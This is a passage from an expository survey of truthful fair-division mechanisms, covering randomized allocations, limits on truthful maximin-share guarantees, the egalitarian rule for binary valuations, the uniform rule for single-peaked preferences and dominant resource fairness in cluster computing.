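The usual way to turn chances into allocations guarantees each agent at least her expected value minus the value of her best item. This is too weak when a single item can be worth her whole TPS. Suppose ten agents all value nine large items at 1 each and a great many small ones at 1 in total, so each agent's TPS is 1. Everyone nominates the same nine items, so everyone has a 10% chance of each item. The usual method gives each agent one item from each block of ten in the ranking. The first block has only nine large items, so one agent gets no large item and only about a tenth of the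 small ones, worth about 0.1.

There is a better lottery with the same chances. The organiser draws one agent to receive all the small items and gives each of the others a large one, so that everybody always gets 1. Whoever misses a large item has to be compensated with more small ones, and Ma and colleagues do this for any valuations. They call an item high for an agent if it is worth at least 1/6 of her TPS to her, and low otherwise. The mechanism then has four steps:

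1. Reserve high items. A random draw gives each agent at most one of her high items, with chances taken from the formula. An agent whose chances of high items add up to 1 or more always gets one, which already meets her guarantee.
2. Compensate the agents who missed out. Each is entitled to a fraction 1/k of every low item that is still available to her. The number k is at least 2, and larger for agents who miss out more often.
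3. Turn these fractions into whole items. This costs an agent less than the value of one low item.
4. Hand out everything that remains at random, in such a way that each agent's overall chance of each item matches the formula.

The draw in the first step must also satisfy two conditions. Agents who need a lot of compensation must not miss out together too often, or their shares of an item could add up to more than 1. And most of the reserved items must be popular, or other agents might take all the low items that somebody needs. For each condition, Ma and colleagues give an example in which dropping it can leave an agent with almost nothing. They prove that a suitable draw always exists by writing the conditions as linear inequalities whose extreme solutions are whole numbers.

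The fraction 1/6 is easiest to understand when nobody has any high items. Together, the items are then worth n times an agent's TPS to her, and everyone is entitled to 1/(2n) of each available item. An agent has to give up the items that at least half the agents nominate, because her own chance of getting those may be too small. There are n(n − 1) nominations, so there are fewer than 2n such items, and each is worth less than 1/6 of her TPS. She therefore keeps more than two thirds of the total value, and her 1/(2n) share of that is worth more than 1/3 of her TPS. She loses less than 1/6 of her TPS when the fractions are turned into whole items, so she still gets more than 1/6 of it.

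This calculation ignores whatever she receives in the last step, so the mechanism may do better than its guarantee. (Language models drafted the first version of the mechanism, with a guarantee of 1/7, and one of them later found the 1/6.)

The rotating order guarantees more than 1/6 for up to 31 agents, so nominations have a stronger guarantee only for groups of 32 or more. However, the rotating order guarantees only a proportional share before the draw, while nominations also rule out envy.

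### How much truthfulness must cost

*On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (Babaioff and Frosh, November 2026) sets upper limits on these guarantees. No lottery that is truthful in expectation can guarantee more than 2/3 of the MMS to two agents, 6/7 to three, or 9/10 to four or more, even if the organiser may discard items. An AI model derived these limits by adapting Lin and colleagues' constructions for dividing chores.

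The proof for two agents uses four items and three possible valuations. We multiply a valuation by 3 where that avoids fractions, and δ is a very small positive number.

| Type | a | b | c | d | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 + δ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a truthful lottery always gave both agents more than 2/3 of their MMS. Types A and C then need a value of at least 3. If δ is small enough, type B needs a value of more than 2 + δ. It therefore needs at least two items, including a or b.

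1. Let agent 1 report A and agent 2 report C. Agent 1 must get b and agent 2 must get a, since an agent without her favourite would need all three other items. They share c and d, so their values add up to at most 8.
2. If agent 1 reported B instead, she would get b and at least one of c and d, which is worth at least 4 to type A. So honesty must also get her at least 4 on average. By the same argument, agent 2 must get at least 4. Both therefore get exactly 4.
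3. So when agent 1 reports B against C, she cannot receive more than one of c and d on average, or type A would sometimes lie. An honest agent of type B therefore gets b and one of these items on average, worth 3 to her. Swapping the agents' names gives the same limit for agent 2.
4. Now let both report C. One must get a, and the other b, c and d. At least one of the agents gets a no more than half the time. If that agent is really of type B, reporting C gets her an average of at least half of 2 + δ plus half of 4, which is 3 + δ/2. Honesty would get her at most 3, so she lies.

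The two-agent mechanism of Babaioff and colleagues reaches this limit, guaranteeing each agent two-thirds of her maximin share (MMS). An organiser who knew the valuations could give both agents their full MMS, so requiring truthfulness lowers the guarantee by a third. Any mechanism that guarantees both agents their full MMS will, in some cases, give an honest agent at most 23/24 of what she could get by lying.

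For larger groups, the limit of 9/10 comes from a case with n + 5 items. With at most n + 5 items, an allocation that gives everybody their full MMS always exists, so the loss is due entirely to incentives. This loss does not disappear as the group grows. By contrast, two teams showed in 2026 that when the organiser knows the valuations, the guarantee approaches the full MMS as the number of agents increases. The revelation principle extends these limits to any procedure with dominant strategies, but not to procedures in which honesty is only a Bayesian equilibrium.

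For large numbers of agents, the best guarantee that is compatible with truthfulness lies somewhere between 1/6 and 9/10.

### Envy-freeness when there are many items

Worst cases like these may be rare. Garg, Narayan and Shen (2026), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, assume random values and many more items than agents. Their lottery is truthful in expectation and produces an envy-free allocation with high probability.

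Unlike Halpern and colleagues, they allow values to be correlated across agents and allow some agents to be more likely than others to value an item most. The fairness result depends on the random model but truthfulness does not, so agents do not need to know how likely different values are.

The table brings the guarantees for indivisible items together, with the limits in the last three rows:

| | Agents | Before the draw | In the outcome |
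|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and Tao | 2 | Envy-free | EF1 |
| Bu and Tao | 3 | Proportional | Envy-free after adding one item and removing one |
| Bu and Tao | n | Envy-free | Envy-free after adding (n − 1)² items and removing n − 1 |
| Bu and Tao | n | Envy-free | 1/n of the MMS |
| Babaioff and colleagues | 2 | Envy-free | 2/3 of the TPS |
| Babaioff and colleagues | n | Proportional | 1/(Hₙ₋₁ + 2) of the TPS |
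| Ma and colleagues | n | Envy-free | 1/6 of the TPS |
| Garg and colleagues | n | – | Envy-free with high probability, for many items with random values |
| Limit (Babaioff and Frosh) | 2 | – | 2/3 of the MMS |
| Limit (Babaioff and Frosh) | 3 | – | 6/7 of the MMS |
| Limit (Babaioff and Frosh) | 4 or more | – | 9/10 of the MMS |

### Agents who care about risk

All these mechanisms assume that agents maximise their expected value. Babaioff and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the assumption is standard in mechanism design. But someone who inherits once in her life may well prefer a certain 10 to an even chance of 0 or 21, and then truthfulness in expectation gives her no reason to be honest.

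Suppose two agents both value items a, b, c and d at 10, 6, 5 and 1, and the organiser uses the EF1 split and a coin toss. Both rankings pair a with b and c with d, and the split must separate each pair, which leaves two possible splits. If the organiser bundles a with c and b with d, each agent gets 15 or 7. But if agent 1 claims to prefer c to b, her ranking pairs a with c and b with d instead. The only possible split then bundles a with d and b with c, and she gets 11 for certain. Her expected value is 11 either way, but a cautious agent would lie to avoid the risk of getting 7.

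An agent who likes risk might lie in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with values of 10, 9, 2 and 1, agent 1 gets either 12 or 10 if she is honest. The same false ranking would pair a with b, giving her either 19 or 3.

The ex post guarantees partly answer this. An honest agent receives her guaranteed share in every outcome, whatever her attitude to risk and whatever the others report. A liar loses this protection, because the guarantee applies to the values she reports. If the gambler ends up with a bundle worth 3 to her while the other is worth 19, the allocation is not EF1 by her true values.

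This limits what an honest agent can lose by bad luck, but it does not make honesty her best strategy. The cautious agent in the example had an EF1 guarantee and still did better by lying. A guarantee of 1/6 of the TPS is also low enough that an agent might give it up if she could secure a middling bundle by lying.

Even agents who maximise expected value may have little reason to report carefully. With equal chances, every report gives an agent the same expected value, and with nominations, only her choice of n − 1 items matters. The guarantees for Ma and colleagues' mechanism also depend on how much she values each item, but she gains nothing on average by reporting those values accurately. If she reports them carelessly, the allocation may be fair according to her report but unfair according to her true values.

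An organiser could insist on truthfulness for every draw instead, but each draw would then be subject to the limits on deterministic truthful mechanisms.

The assumption about risk is easiest to accept when the stakes are small or when the division happens often enough for good and bad draws to even out, as when a company allocates server time every week. Agents must also trust the draw. Babaioff and colleagues' exactly truthful mechanisms list every possible allocation with its probability, in at most n · m entries, so each agent can check her chances and the agents can run the draw themselves.

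## Preferences with only two levels of value

Most of the impossibility results for additive valuations rely on agents who care much more about some items than about others. Suppose instead that each agent wants some of the items and cares only about how many of those she gets. Every item is then worth either 1 or 0 to her, and her report is a list of the items she wants.

If a person either wants an item or doesn't, she can lie in only two ways, by leaving a wanted item off her list or by adding an unwanted one. A rule that favours whoever has least can make both lies pointless. Leaving off a wanted item may strengthen her claim to others, but she loses the item she hid. Adding an unwanted item may get her that item, but it weakens her claim to the ones she wants.

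### The egalitarian rule

The rule works as follows:

1. Set aside the items that nobody wants.
2. Give every other item to somebody who wants it, so that the agent with the fewest items has as many as possible. Subject to that, do the same for the agent with the second fewest, and so on.
3. If several allocations pass this test, choose one that gives agent 1 the most items, then agent 2, and so on in a fixed order.

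The organiser does not have to compare all the allocations. She can start from any allocation that gives every wanted item to somebody who wants it, and then pass items along chains of agents:

| | Wants | Start | After one chain | After breaking ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a, b | – | a | a, b |
| Agent 2 | a, b, c | a, b | b, c | c |
| Agent 3 | c, d, e | c, d, e | d, e | d, e |

At the start, agent 3 has three items and agent 1 has none. Agent 3 passes c to agent 2, who passes a to agent 1. The organiser repeats this while a chain leads from one agent to another who has at least two fewer items. She then breaks ties by going through the agents in order and looking for a chain that brings each an item from a later agent who has exactly one more. Here agent 2 passes b to agent 1.

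Agent 1 now has everything she wants, but agents 2 and 3 might try to do better by lying:

| Lie | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Wanted items the liar gets | If honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 hides c | a or b | b or a | c, d, e | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 claims d | a, b | c, d | e | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 hides d and e | a or b | b or a | c | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 3 claims a | a, b | c | d, e | 2 | 2 |

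Agent 2 can get an extra item by claiming to want d, but he has no use for it. Agent 3 can get c by hiding that she wants d and e, because without c she would seem to have nothing, but she gives up two items she wants to get one.

### Why no lie works

Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, proved that this rule is truthful, Pareto-efficient and EF1 for any number of agents, and that a computer can run it quickly. They also proved that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. (This is weaker than the group strategy-proofness that Pápai studied, which also excludes lies that benefit some members and harm none.)

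EF1 follows from the chains. If an agent still envied another after one item was removed from the other's bundle, the other would have at least two more items than she has, including one she wants. The organiser would already have passed that item to her.

The argument for truthfulness is longer. Suppose agent i gets k wanted items when she is honest.

1. Form a group of agent i and everyone with fewer than k items. Add anyone who holds an item that a member wants, and repeat until there is nobody left to add. The group then holds every item its members want. No member has more than k + 1 items, and any member with k + 1 comes before agent i in the tie-breaking order. Otherwise the organiser would have moved an item along a chain.
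2. Suppose a lie gets agent i at least k + 1 wanted items. Consider the members that a chain from her could now reach. At least one of them, j, must have fewer items than before. Otherwise agent i and these members would together hold an item that used to belong to a member out of reach. But that member wants the item, so a chain could reach that member after all.
3. Agent j now has at most k items and agent i at least k + 1. If the gap is two or more, the organiser would have passed an item along the chain to j. If it is exactly one, j used to have k + 1 items and so comes before agent i in the order, and the organiser would have passed the item on to break the tie.

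With yes-or-no values, the egalitarian rule also maximises the product of the agents' values whenever everybody can get something. If one agent has x items and another has y, moving one item from the first to the second raises the product exactly when x is at least y + 2, which is also the condition for passing an item along a chain.

### Are there other good rules?

Fairness and efficiency alone do not single out the egalitarian rule. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, give an example with eight items where agent 1 wants the first four and agent 2 wants the last six. The egalitarian rule gives each agent four items. But giving agent 1 the first two and agent 2 the other six is also efficient, and it is envy-free because agent 1 wants only two of agent 2's items, as many as it already has.

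Brandl and colleagues prove that a rule must be egalitarian, up to how it breaks ties, if it is truthful, neutral and EF1, hands out exactly the items that somebody wants, and does not change the allocation when an agent stops asking for an item she did not get. All five conditions are needed for this result. A serial dictatorship, for example, satisfies all of them except EF1.

With two agents, the proof adds, one at a time, to the items wanted by the agent who gets fewer. Suppose agent 2 gets k items and agent 1 gets at least k + 2, including one that agent 2 wants. If agent 2 wants another of agent 1's items, truthfulness, neutrality and the last condition prevent him from getting more than k. Repeating this step leads to a case where agent 2 wants k + 2 of the items that agent 1 has but still gets only k, so the allocation is not EF1.

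### Why some items must stay unassigned

Agent 3's lie about d and e fails only because the organiser sets those items aside. If she had to give them to someone and chose agent 3, agent 3 would get c, d and e.

Halpern and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism can always choose an egalitarian allocation and hand out every item, even with two agents and six items. Suppose both agents want only a and b, so each gets one of them. The mechanism must also hand out the other four items, so one agent gets at least two of these, say agent 1 gets c and d. Now suppose agent 1 wants a, b, c and d, while agent 2 still wants only a and b. If agent 1 is honest, the egalitarian allocation gives her c and d and gives agent 2 a and b. If she hides that she wants c and d, she still gets them, plus a or b.

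This does not rule out every fair mechanism that hands out everything. Halpern and colleagues used a computer search to find a deterministic rule for two agents and six items that is truthful, efficient and EF1. They left open whether one exists for seven or more items. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020) showed in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* that no deterministic truthful mechanism can always hand out every item, maximise the agents' total value and satisfy the stricter EFX standard, even for two agents.

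If everybody is honest, the group loses nothing when an item is left unassigned, because nobody in it wants the item. The organiser could keep the item or give it to an outsider, but she must not return it to the group, or people will start to hide what they want.

### The same idea for a cake

Chen and colleagues had already used a similar rule to divide cakes when each agent wants some parts equally and the rest not at all. One of their examples is a shared server. A researcher cannot use it at certain times, but otherwise wants as much time on it as possible.

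For every group of agents, the mechanism finds the total length of cake that at least one member wants and divides it by the number of members. The group with the smallest average goes first, and each member gets exactly that average length, all of it cake she wants. The mechanism then repeats the process for the remaining agents and cake.

Suppose agent 1 wants the first 0.1 of the cake, agent 2 the first 0.39 and agent 3 the first 0.6. Agent 1 alone has the smallest average, so she gets all she wants. Of the remaining cake, agent 2 wants 0.29 and agent 3 wants 0.5, but their average as a pair is only 0.25, so each gets 0.25.

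If agent 2 claims to want only the first 0.3, his average falls to 0.2 and he gets only that much. If he claims the whole cake, he and agent 3 get 0.45 each. But his share then includes the last 0.4 of the cake, which neither of them wants, so at most 0.05 of it is cake he wants.

With two agents, an agent who hides a length k that only she wants loses k and gets at most k/2 more of the cake that both want. If she claims an extra length k that nobody wants, she gets that piece but no more of the shared cake than before.

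Chen and colleagues proved that the mechanism is truthful, efficient, proportional and envy-free for any number of agents. With general piecewise-constant densities, no deterministic truthful mechanism is even proportional. To stay truthful, the mechanism has to discard cake that no agent claims. Suppose agent 1 wants the first 0.6 of the cake and agent 2 the first 0.2, and the organiser splits unclaimed cake equally, giving agent 1 the left half. If agent 1 is honest, she gets two-thirds of the cake she wants. If she claims to want only the first 0.2, she gets half of that and the left half of the rest, which is five-sixths of what she wants.

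### Items with diminishing returns

So far in the item version, an agent's value has been the number of wanted items she gets, but sometimes she cannot use them all. Babaioff and colleagues describe art students who want as many shifts as possible as museum guides, though a student may be able to work only two a week. Each extra shift adds 1 to her value if she can fit it in and 0 if she can't. A shift that adds nothing to a set of shifts also adds nothing to any larger set containing them.

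They prove that, for such preferences, the egalitarian rule is still truthful, fills as many shifts as possible and satisfies EFX. It also maximises the combined value of the k worst-off agents for every k. When values are additive, every agent gets at least her MMS. The museum can add restrictions, such as a ban on working two shifts in one day, by treating them as part of each student's preferences.

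The organiser can also choose the tie-breaking order by lot. The mechanism is then truthful for every draw and envy-free before the draw, and every outcome keeps the other guarantees. In the example with three agents, agents 1 and 2 would each get 1.5 wanted items on average, instead of 2 and 1 respectively.

Diminishing returns are essential, however. Suppose a student can work either on weekdays or at weekends, but not both. If she has two weekday shifts, one weekend shift is worthless to her, but if she already has two of each, a third weekend shift is valuable. Babaioff and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism, even one that uses a lottery, can always maximise total value for a class of yes-or-no preferences that includes hers.

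### When wanted items are not quite equal

The egalitarian rule controls how many wanted items an agent gets, but not which ones. In the example with three agents, suppose agent 2 values a at 1.01 and b and c at 1 each. If he is honest, he gets c. If he asks only for a, he gets a, which he prefers, because the rule would otherwise leave him with nothing.

If an agent values every wanted item at between 1 and 1 + ε, no lie can raise her total value by more than a factor of 1 + ε. To make truth-telling exactly optimal, Babaioff and colleagues use a lottery that holds back one or two random items and hands them out separately, in order of priority. An agent who lies to get a slightly better item risks losing one of the held-back items, and this risk outweighs the gain if ε is below 1/(nm³). With three agents and five items, that bound is about 0.27%.

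No deterministic mechanism can do this, even for tiny differences, if it is truthful, hands out every wanted item, and gives at least one wanted item to any agent who asks for n items, where n is the number of agents.

### Two positive values, then three

Suppose now that every agent values every item, but only at one of two levels. Bu and Tao note that maximising the product of values is then no longer truthful. Take the values 3 and 1, and suppose both agents report the first row of this table:

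| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents' reports | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent's true values | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The largest product is 3 × 3, so one agent gets a and the other gets b, c and d. Suppose the agent who gets b, c and d really has the values in the second row. If she had reported them, the largest product would have been 4 × 4, and she would have got b and either c or d, worth 4 to her. By lying, she gets b, c and d, worth 5 to her. An egalitarian rule that equalises the agents' values would choose the same allocations, so she would gain from the same lie.

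The organiser can remove the incentive to lie by tossing a coin to decide who gets a and who gets the other three items. Lying then gives this agent 3 or 5, an average of 4, which is no better than honesty.

For any two values, Bu and Tao construct a lottery that is truthful in expectation and produces only efficient EF1 allocations. The lottery hands out every item even if one of the values is zero, so an organiser willing to use chance does not have to discard anything when preferences are yes-or-no.

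Bu and Tao prove that when two agents' values for items can take three levels, not even a truthful lottery can guarantee both efficiency and envy-freeness up to adding and removing fixed numbers of items, however large those numbers are. With a third level, an agent can lie about a middle-value item by reporting it as either high or low.

| Possible values of an item | Truthful mechanism that is efficient and EF1 |
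|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Yes, without chance, if unwanted items can stay unassigned |
| Any two values | Yes, with a lottery |
| Three values | No, even with a lottery and two agents |

Bu and Tao's other lottery for two agents is truthful and EF1 for all additive valuations. It does not contradict the last row because it can produce inefficient allocations.

### Tasks that somebody has to do

An organiser can leave an unwanted item unassigned, but often has to assign every task. *Randomized strategyproof mechanisms with best of both worlds fairness and efficiency* (Sun and Chen, 2025) studies tasks that each agent either does not mind or finds burdensome. The size of the burden may differ from task to task, but it is publicly known and the same for everyone who minds the task.

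They show that no deterministic mechanism can be truthful, efficient and equitable up to one task, even with two agents and four tasks. The last condition means that once some task is removed from an agent's bundle, her total cost is no higher than the other agent's. If both agents mind all four tasks equally, each must get two. Say agent 1 gets a and b. Now suppose agent 1 actually minds only c and d. If she says so, efficiency requires her to do both a and b, and equity requires the agents to split c and d. If she claims to mind all four, she gets only a and b and has no cost.

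Sun and Chen's lottery avoids this problem. If some agents don't mind a task, the organiser assigns it to one of them at random. The agents then take turns in a random order to receive the remaining tasks, starting with the least burdensome. An agent who falsely claims not to mind a task only becomes more likely to get it. Falsely claiming to mind a task doesn't help her either, because she avoids only a task that is no burden to her, and she may add to everyone's burden if nobody else is willing to do it.

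Before the draw, nobody envies anyone else and all agents have the same expected cost. Every outcome is efficient, EF1 and equitable up to one task, and the highest cost to any agent is at most twice the lowest possible. No group can lie so that some members gain in expectation and none lose. The organiser can minimise the highest cost by finding the most even division of the tasks that everyone minds, but this is NP-hard.

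These guarantees do not extend to tasks with two possible positive costs, even if the organiser knows everybody's preferences. Sun and Chen give an example, due to Freeman and others, with four agents and eight tasks. For agents 1 and 2, every task costs 10. For agents 3 and 4, one task costs 73 and the others cost 1 each. Equity and efficiency require that agents 1 and 2 do one task each, so agent 3 or 4 must do at least three. At least one of agents 1 and 2 has a task that would cost her only 1, and she envies that agent even after one of her own tasks is removed.

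### How realistic are two levels?

Two-level preferences are most plausible when the items are interchangeable and people care mainly about whether they can use them at all, as with equal blocks of server time or shifts with the same length and pay. People can report such preferences easily by ticking boxes, as in approval voting, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable.

The assumption is much less plausible for inheritances and course seats. An heir may want both a painting and a chair but would rarely value them equally, and students usually prefer some acceptable courses to others. An organiser can still give them a form with boxes to tick, but they would still prefer some of the ticked items to others. A student who cares most about one popular course could then ask only for that course, as agent 2 did with a.

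If the items each person wants differ in value by at most about 5%, the bound limits the gain from any lie to about 5%, and few people would bother to look for one. If some wanted items are worth several times as much as others, a yes-or-no form offers little protection against lying. For tasks, the organiser must also know the costs. That is a reasonable requirement for a night shift with a standard rate of pay, but less so for household chores, because people who dislike cleaning may dislike it to very different degrees.

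## Preferences with a single ideal amount or fixed proportions

Yes-or-no preferences leave an agent few ways to lie. Agents are similarly limited when each wants a particular amount of one thing, or needs several things in fixed proportions. Both of these kinds of preference allow truthful, efficient mechanisms with no lottery and no dictator.

Preferences are single-peaked if each agent has an ideal amount, called her peak, and, on each side of the peak, likes amounts less the further they are from it. If her ideal is 5 hours of work, she prefers 4 to 3 and 6 to 7. She may prefer 3 to 6 or 6 to 3, so two agents with the same ideal can still have different preferences.

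### Choosing one amount for everybody

Suppose three neighbours must decide how many hours a week their shared workshop will open, from 0 to 30. Their ideals are 12, 14 and 28. If they use the average of what they report, honest answers give 18 hours, but the first neighbour can lower this to 14 by reporting 0.

The median, or middle report, is also 14, and nobody can gain by lying about their ideal. The second neighbour already has hers. The third would like longer hours, but the median stays at 14 unless he reports less than 14, which lowers it. The first would like shorter hours but can only make them longer. Nobody is a dictator, because any of the three could be in the middle if their ideals were different. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, since it assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order.

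*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes all the truthful, efficient and anonymous rules that ask n agents only for their ideals, where anonymous means treating all agents alike. They are exactly the rules that take the median of the agents' ideals and n − 1 fixed ballots. With three neighbours, fixed ballots at 0 and 30 cancel out and leave the ordinary median, while two ballots at 0 select the lowest ideal. Because there are fewer fixed ballots than agents, the result always lies within the range of the ideals and is therefore efficient.

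The median with fixed ballots at 10 and 20 gives the same amount as averaging does in equilibrium. If the neighbours know one another's ideals and use the average of their reports, they reach a Nash equilibrium when the first reports 0, the second 12 and the third 30. The average is then 14, the second neighbour's ideal. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, shows more generally that the equilibrium outcome of averaging is the median with evenly spaced fixed ballots. A form that computes this median is truthful, so here the organiser can get the Nash equilibrium outcome in dominant strategies, which was impossible with round-robin.

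### The uniform rule

A median gives everyone the same outcome, so it cannot be used to divide something among them. *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) considers partners who must share a fixed amount of work and earn in proportion to what they do. Each has an ideal workload, but these ideals may add up to more or less than the total work.

Efficiency here means that nobody gets more than her ideal if the ideals add up to more than the total, and nobody gets less than her ideal if they add up to less. Otherwise somebody with too much could pass a little to somebody with too little, and both would gain.

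The uniform rule meets this condition while keeping the shares as equal as possible. If agent i's ideal is pᵢ and the total is T, her share is

- min(pᵢ, λ) if the ideals add up to at least T
- max(pᵢ, μ) if they add up to less

where the organiser sets the common limit, λ or μ, so that the shares add up to T. With ideals of 2, 4 and 6, the limit is 4 when there are 10 units and 4.5 when there are 15:

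| | Ideal | Share of 10 units | Share of 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Dividing the 10 units in proportion to the reported ideals would also be efficient but not truthful. Agent 2 would get 3.33 by honestly reporting its ideal of 4, but would get 4 by claiming 5.33.

To see that the uniform rule is truthful, suppose the ideals add up to more than T. An agent who gets her ideal has no reason to lie, so consider one who gets λ and wants more.

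1. If she reports any other amount above λ and the total is still too small, the limit does not change and she still gets λ.
2. If she reports less than λ and the total is still too small, she gets at most what she reported.
3. If she reports so little that the total is now large enough, the others each get at least their ideals. When she was honest, they got at most their ideals. They therefore have at least as much as before, and she has no more.

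She cannot get more than λ by lying. The same argument works in reverse when the ideals add up to less than T and an agent wants a smaller share.

### Why no other rule will do

Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only truthful, efficient and anonymous rule for this problem. The theorem remains true if envy-freeness replaces anonymity. Weymark (1999) showed in *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* that the theorem also holds for single-peaked preferences that are not continuous.

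The proof first shows that under any truthful and efficient rule, an agent's menu is an unbroken range of amounts, and she gets the amount in it nearest to her ideal. Anonymity and the fixed total then determine the range. Suppose three agents share 10 units and each wants all 10. Anonymity gives each of them 3.33. If agent 1 wanted nothing, efficiency would give her nothing, so her menu runs from 0 to 3.33. If she wants 2, she gets 2, and the other two get 4 each. The proof settles the other cases by changing the ideals one at a time.

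*Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) replaces truthfulness with a weaker condition, that no lie is obviously profitable. The uniform rule is still the only rule that satisfies this condition along with efficiency, consistency and a guarantee that anyone whose ideal is an equal share receives it.

An organiser may not want anonymity if the agents have different claims. Novikov describes a larger family of truthful and efficient rules, due to Barberà, Jackson and Neme, in which agents can have different guaranteed shares.

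### The parallel Soviet work

Soviet researchers arrived at the same rule by studying planning. In 1969, V. N. Burkov formulated what he called the fair play principle, under which a planner gives each agent the plan on her menu that is best according to her report. Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that the principle is equivalent to truthfulness.

Burkov's school also studied rules that give people a reason to inflate their claims. Suppose the organiser divides the 10 units in proportion to claims, which are capped at 10. In equilibrium, the agents with ideals of 2, 4 and 6 claim 5, 10 and 10, and they get 2, 4 and 4, the same amounts as under the uniform rule. Novikov reports that every anonymous rule in a large class gives the same equilibrium allocation as the uniform rule. A 1989 monograph, published two years before Sprumont's paper, used the equilibria of such rules to construct truthful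 ones. Novikov, who belongs to this tradition, does not claim the whole result for it. Benassy had already introduced the uniform rule as a way to ration goods, and Sprumont proved the uniqueness theorem.

### Jobs that need several resources

When there is too little to go round, the uniform rule is what computer scientists call max-min fairness. For example, every user gets an equal share of a processor, except that whatever one user does not need goes to the others. But most computing jobs need memory as well as processors, and extra memory is useless to a job that has run out of processors.

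Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) extended the idea to such jobs in *Dominant Resource Fairness*. An agent's dominant resource is the one her tasks need most of, as a fraction of the total supply. Their mechanism gives every agent the same share of her dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) notes that the mechanism has been widely adopted in cluster computing.

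In the standard example, two agents share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. Each of agent 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so his is processors. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, simplify the calculation by scaling each agent's needs so that the largest is 1:

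| | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Total | 3/2 | 7/6 |

The common share is 1 divided by the largest total, or 2/3. Agent 1 gets 12 GB and 3 processors, enough for three tasks. Agent 2 gets 2 GB and 6 processors, enough for two. Neither agent can use the remaining 4 GB, because the processors have run out. With an equal split of both resources, the agents could have run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks (tasks can be fractional in this model).

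### Why overstating needs does not help

Users do try to cheat such systems. In the slides for their talk, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough. Some users ran pointless loops to make the machines look busy.

The slides compare dominant resource fairness with a market in which each agent starts with an equal share of everything and trades. The market makes fuller use of the machines, but agent 2 can gain there by exaggerating how much memory he needs. The slides give the first two rows of this table, and the same calculation gives the others:

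| Agent 2 claims that a task needs | He gets under dominant resource fairness | Tasks he can run | Tasks he could run under the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 processors, 1 GB (true) | 6 processors, 2 GB | 2 | 1.64 |
| 3 processors, 2 GB | 6 processors, 4 GB | 2 | 1.80 |
| 3 processors, 4 GB | 5.4 processors, 7.2 GB | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 6 processors, 1 GB | 6 processors, 1 GB | 1 | 0.78 |

Parkes and colleagues give a short proof that an agent cannot gain by lying when every agent needs some of every resource. Let x be the common share when an agent is honest and x′ the common share when she lies.

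1. If x′ is no larger than x, she gets no more of her true dominant resource than before, so she can run no more tasks.
2. If x′ is larger than x, take a resource that ran out when she was honest. The others now get more of it, so less is left for her. She needs this resource too, so she can run fewer tasks.

The mechanism can be extended to agents who do not need every resource and to agents who contributed different amounts. Provably, no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members.

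This proof resembles the one for the uniform rule. An agent who is short of her ideal gains only if she gets more, and an agent with fixed proportions gains only if she gets more of everything she needs. A useful lie would therefore have to move her share in one direction. The rule prevents this, because any lie that might have helped leaves the others with at least as much of whatever is scarce. With additive valuations, an agent can also gain by giving up one item for another, so a mechanism must prevent gains from many more lies.

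The advantage shrinks when agents have an ideal amount of each of several goods. Suppose two agents each want more than half of the food and more than half of the fuel. Applying the uniform rule to each good separately gives each agent half of each good. This method is truthful, but both agents might gain by trading food for fuel. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) shows that no other truthful rule improves on this method for some agents without ever harming others.

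Parkes and colleagues show that when only whole tasks have value, no truthful mechanism can be efficient and also guarantee everyone at least what an equal split would give them.

### What truthfulness costs

Dominant resource fairness can achieve a low total utility, where an agent's utility is the fraction of her dominant resource that she can use. Parkes and colleagues give an example with m resources. Each resource has one specialist who needs only that resource, and a large crowd of other agents need all the resources equally. Giving each specialist all of her resource yields a total utility of m, while dominant resource fairness yields a total close to 1. They prove that every truthful mechanism has a worst case about this bad, as does every mechanism that is envy-free or guarantees each agent the value of an equal split.

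But this compares mechanisms with an allocation that gives the crowd nothing. In *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, Bei, Li and Luo (2022) proposed a more useful benchmark, the fair-ratio. Call an allocation fair if nobody envies anyone else and everyone does at least as well as under an equal split. The fair-ratio is the largest possible value of

(highest total utility of any fair allocation) / (total utility under the mechanism).

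A ratio of 1 means that the mechanism always does as well as the best fair allocation.

In September 2026, Lou and Luo (2026) worked out how close truthful mechanisms can come to this ideal, in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*. For two resources, the table gives the best ratio for deterministic mechanisms that are truthful, fair and efficient:

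| Number of resources | Dominant resource fairness | Best truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Between 1 + 1/(9n + 6) and 1 + 1/n |
| m, for any m of at least 3 | m | m |

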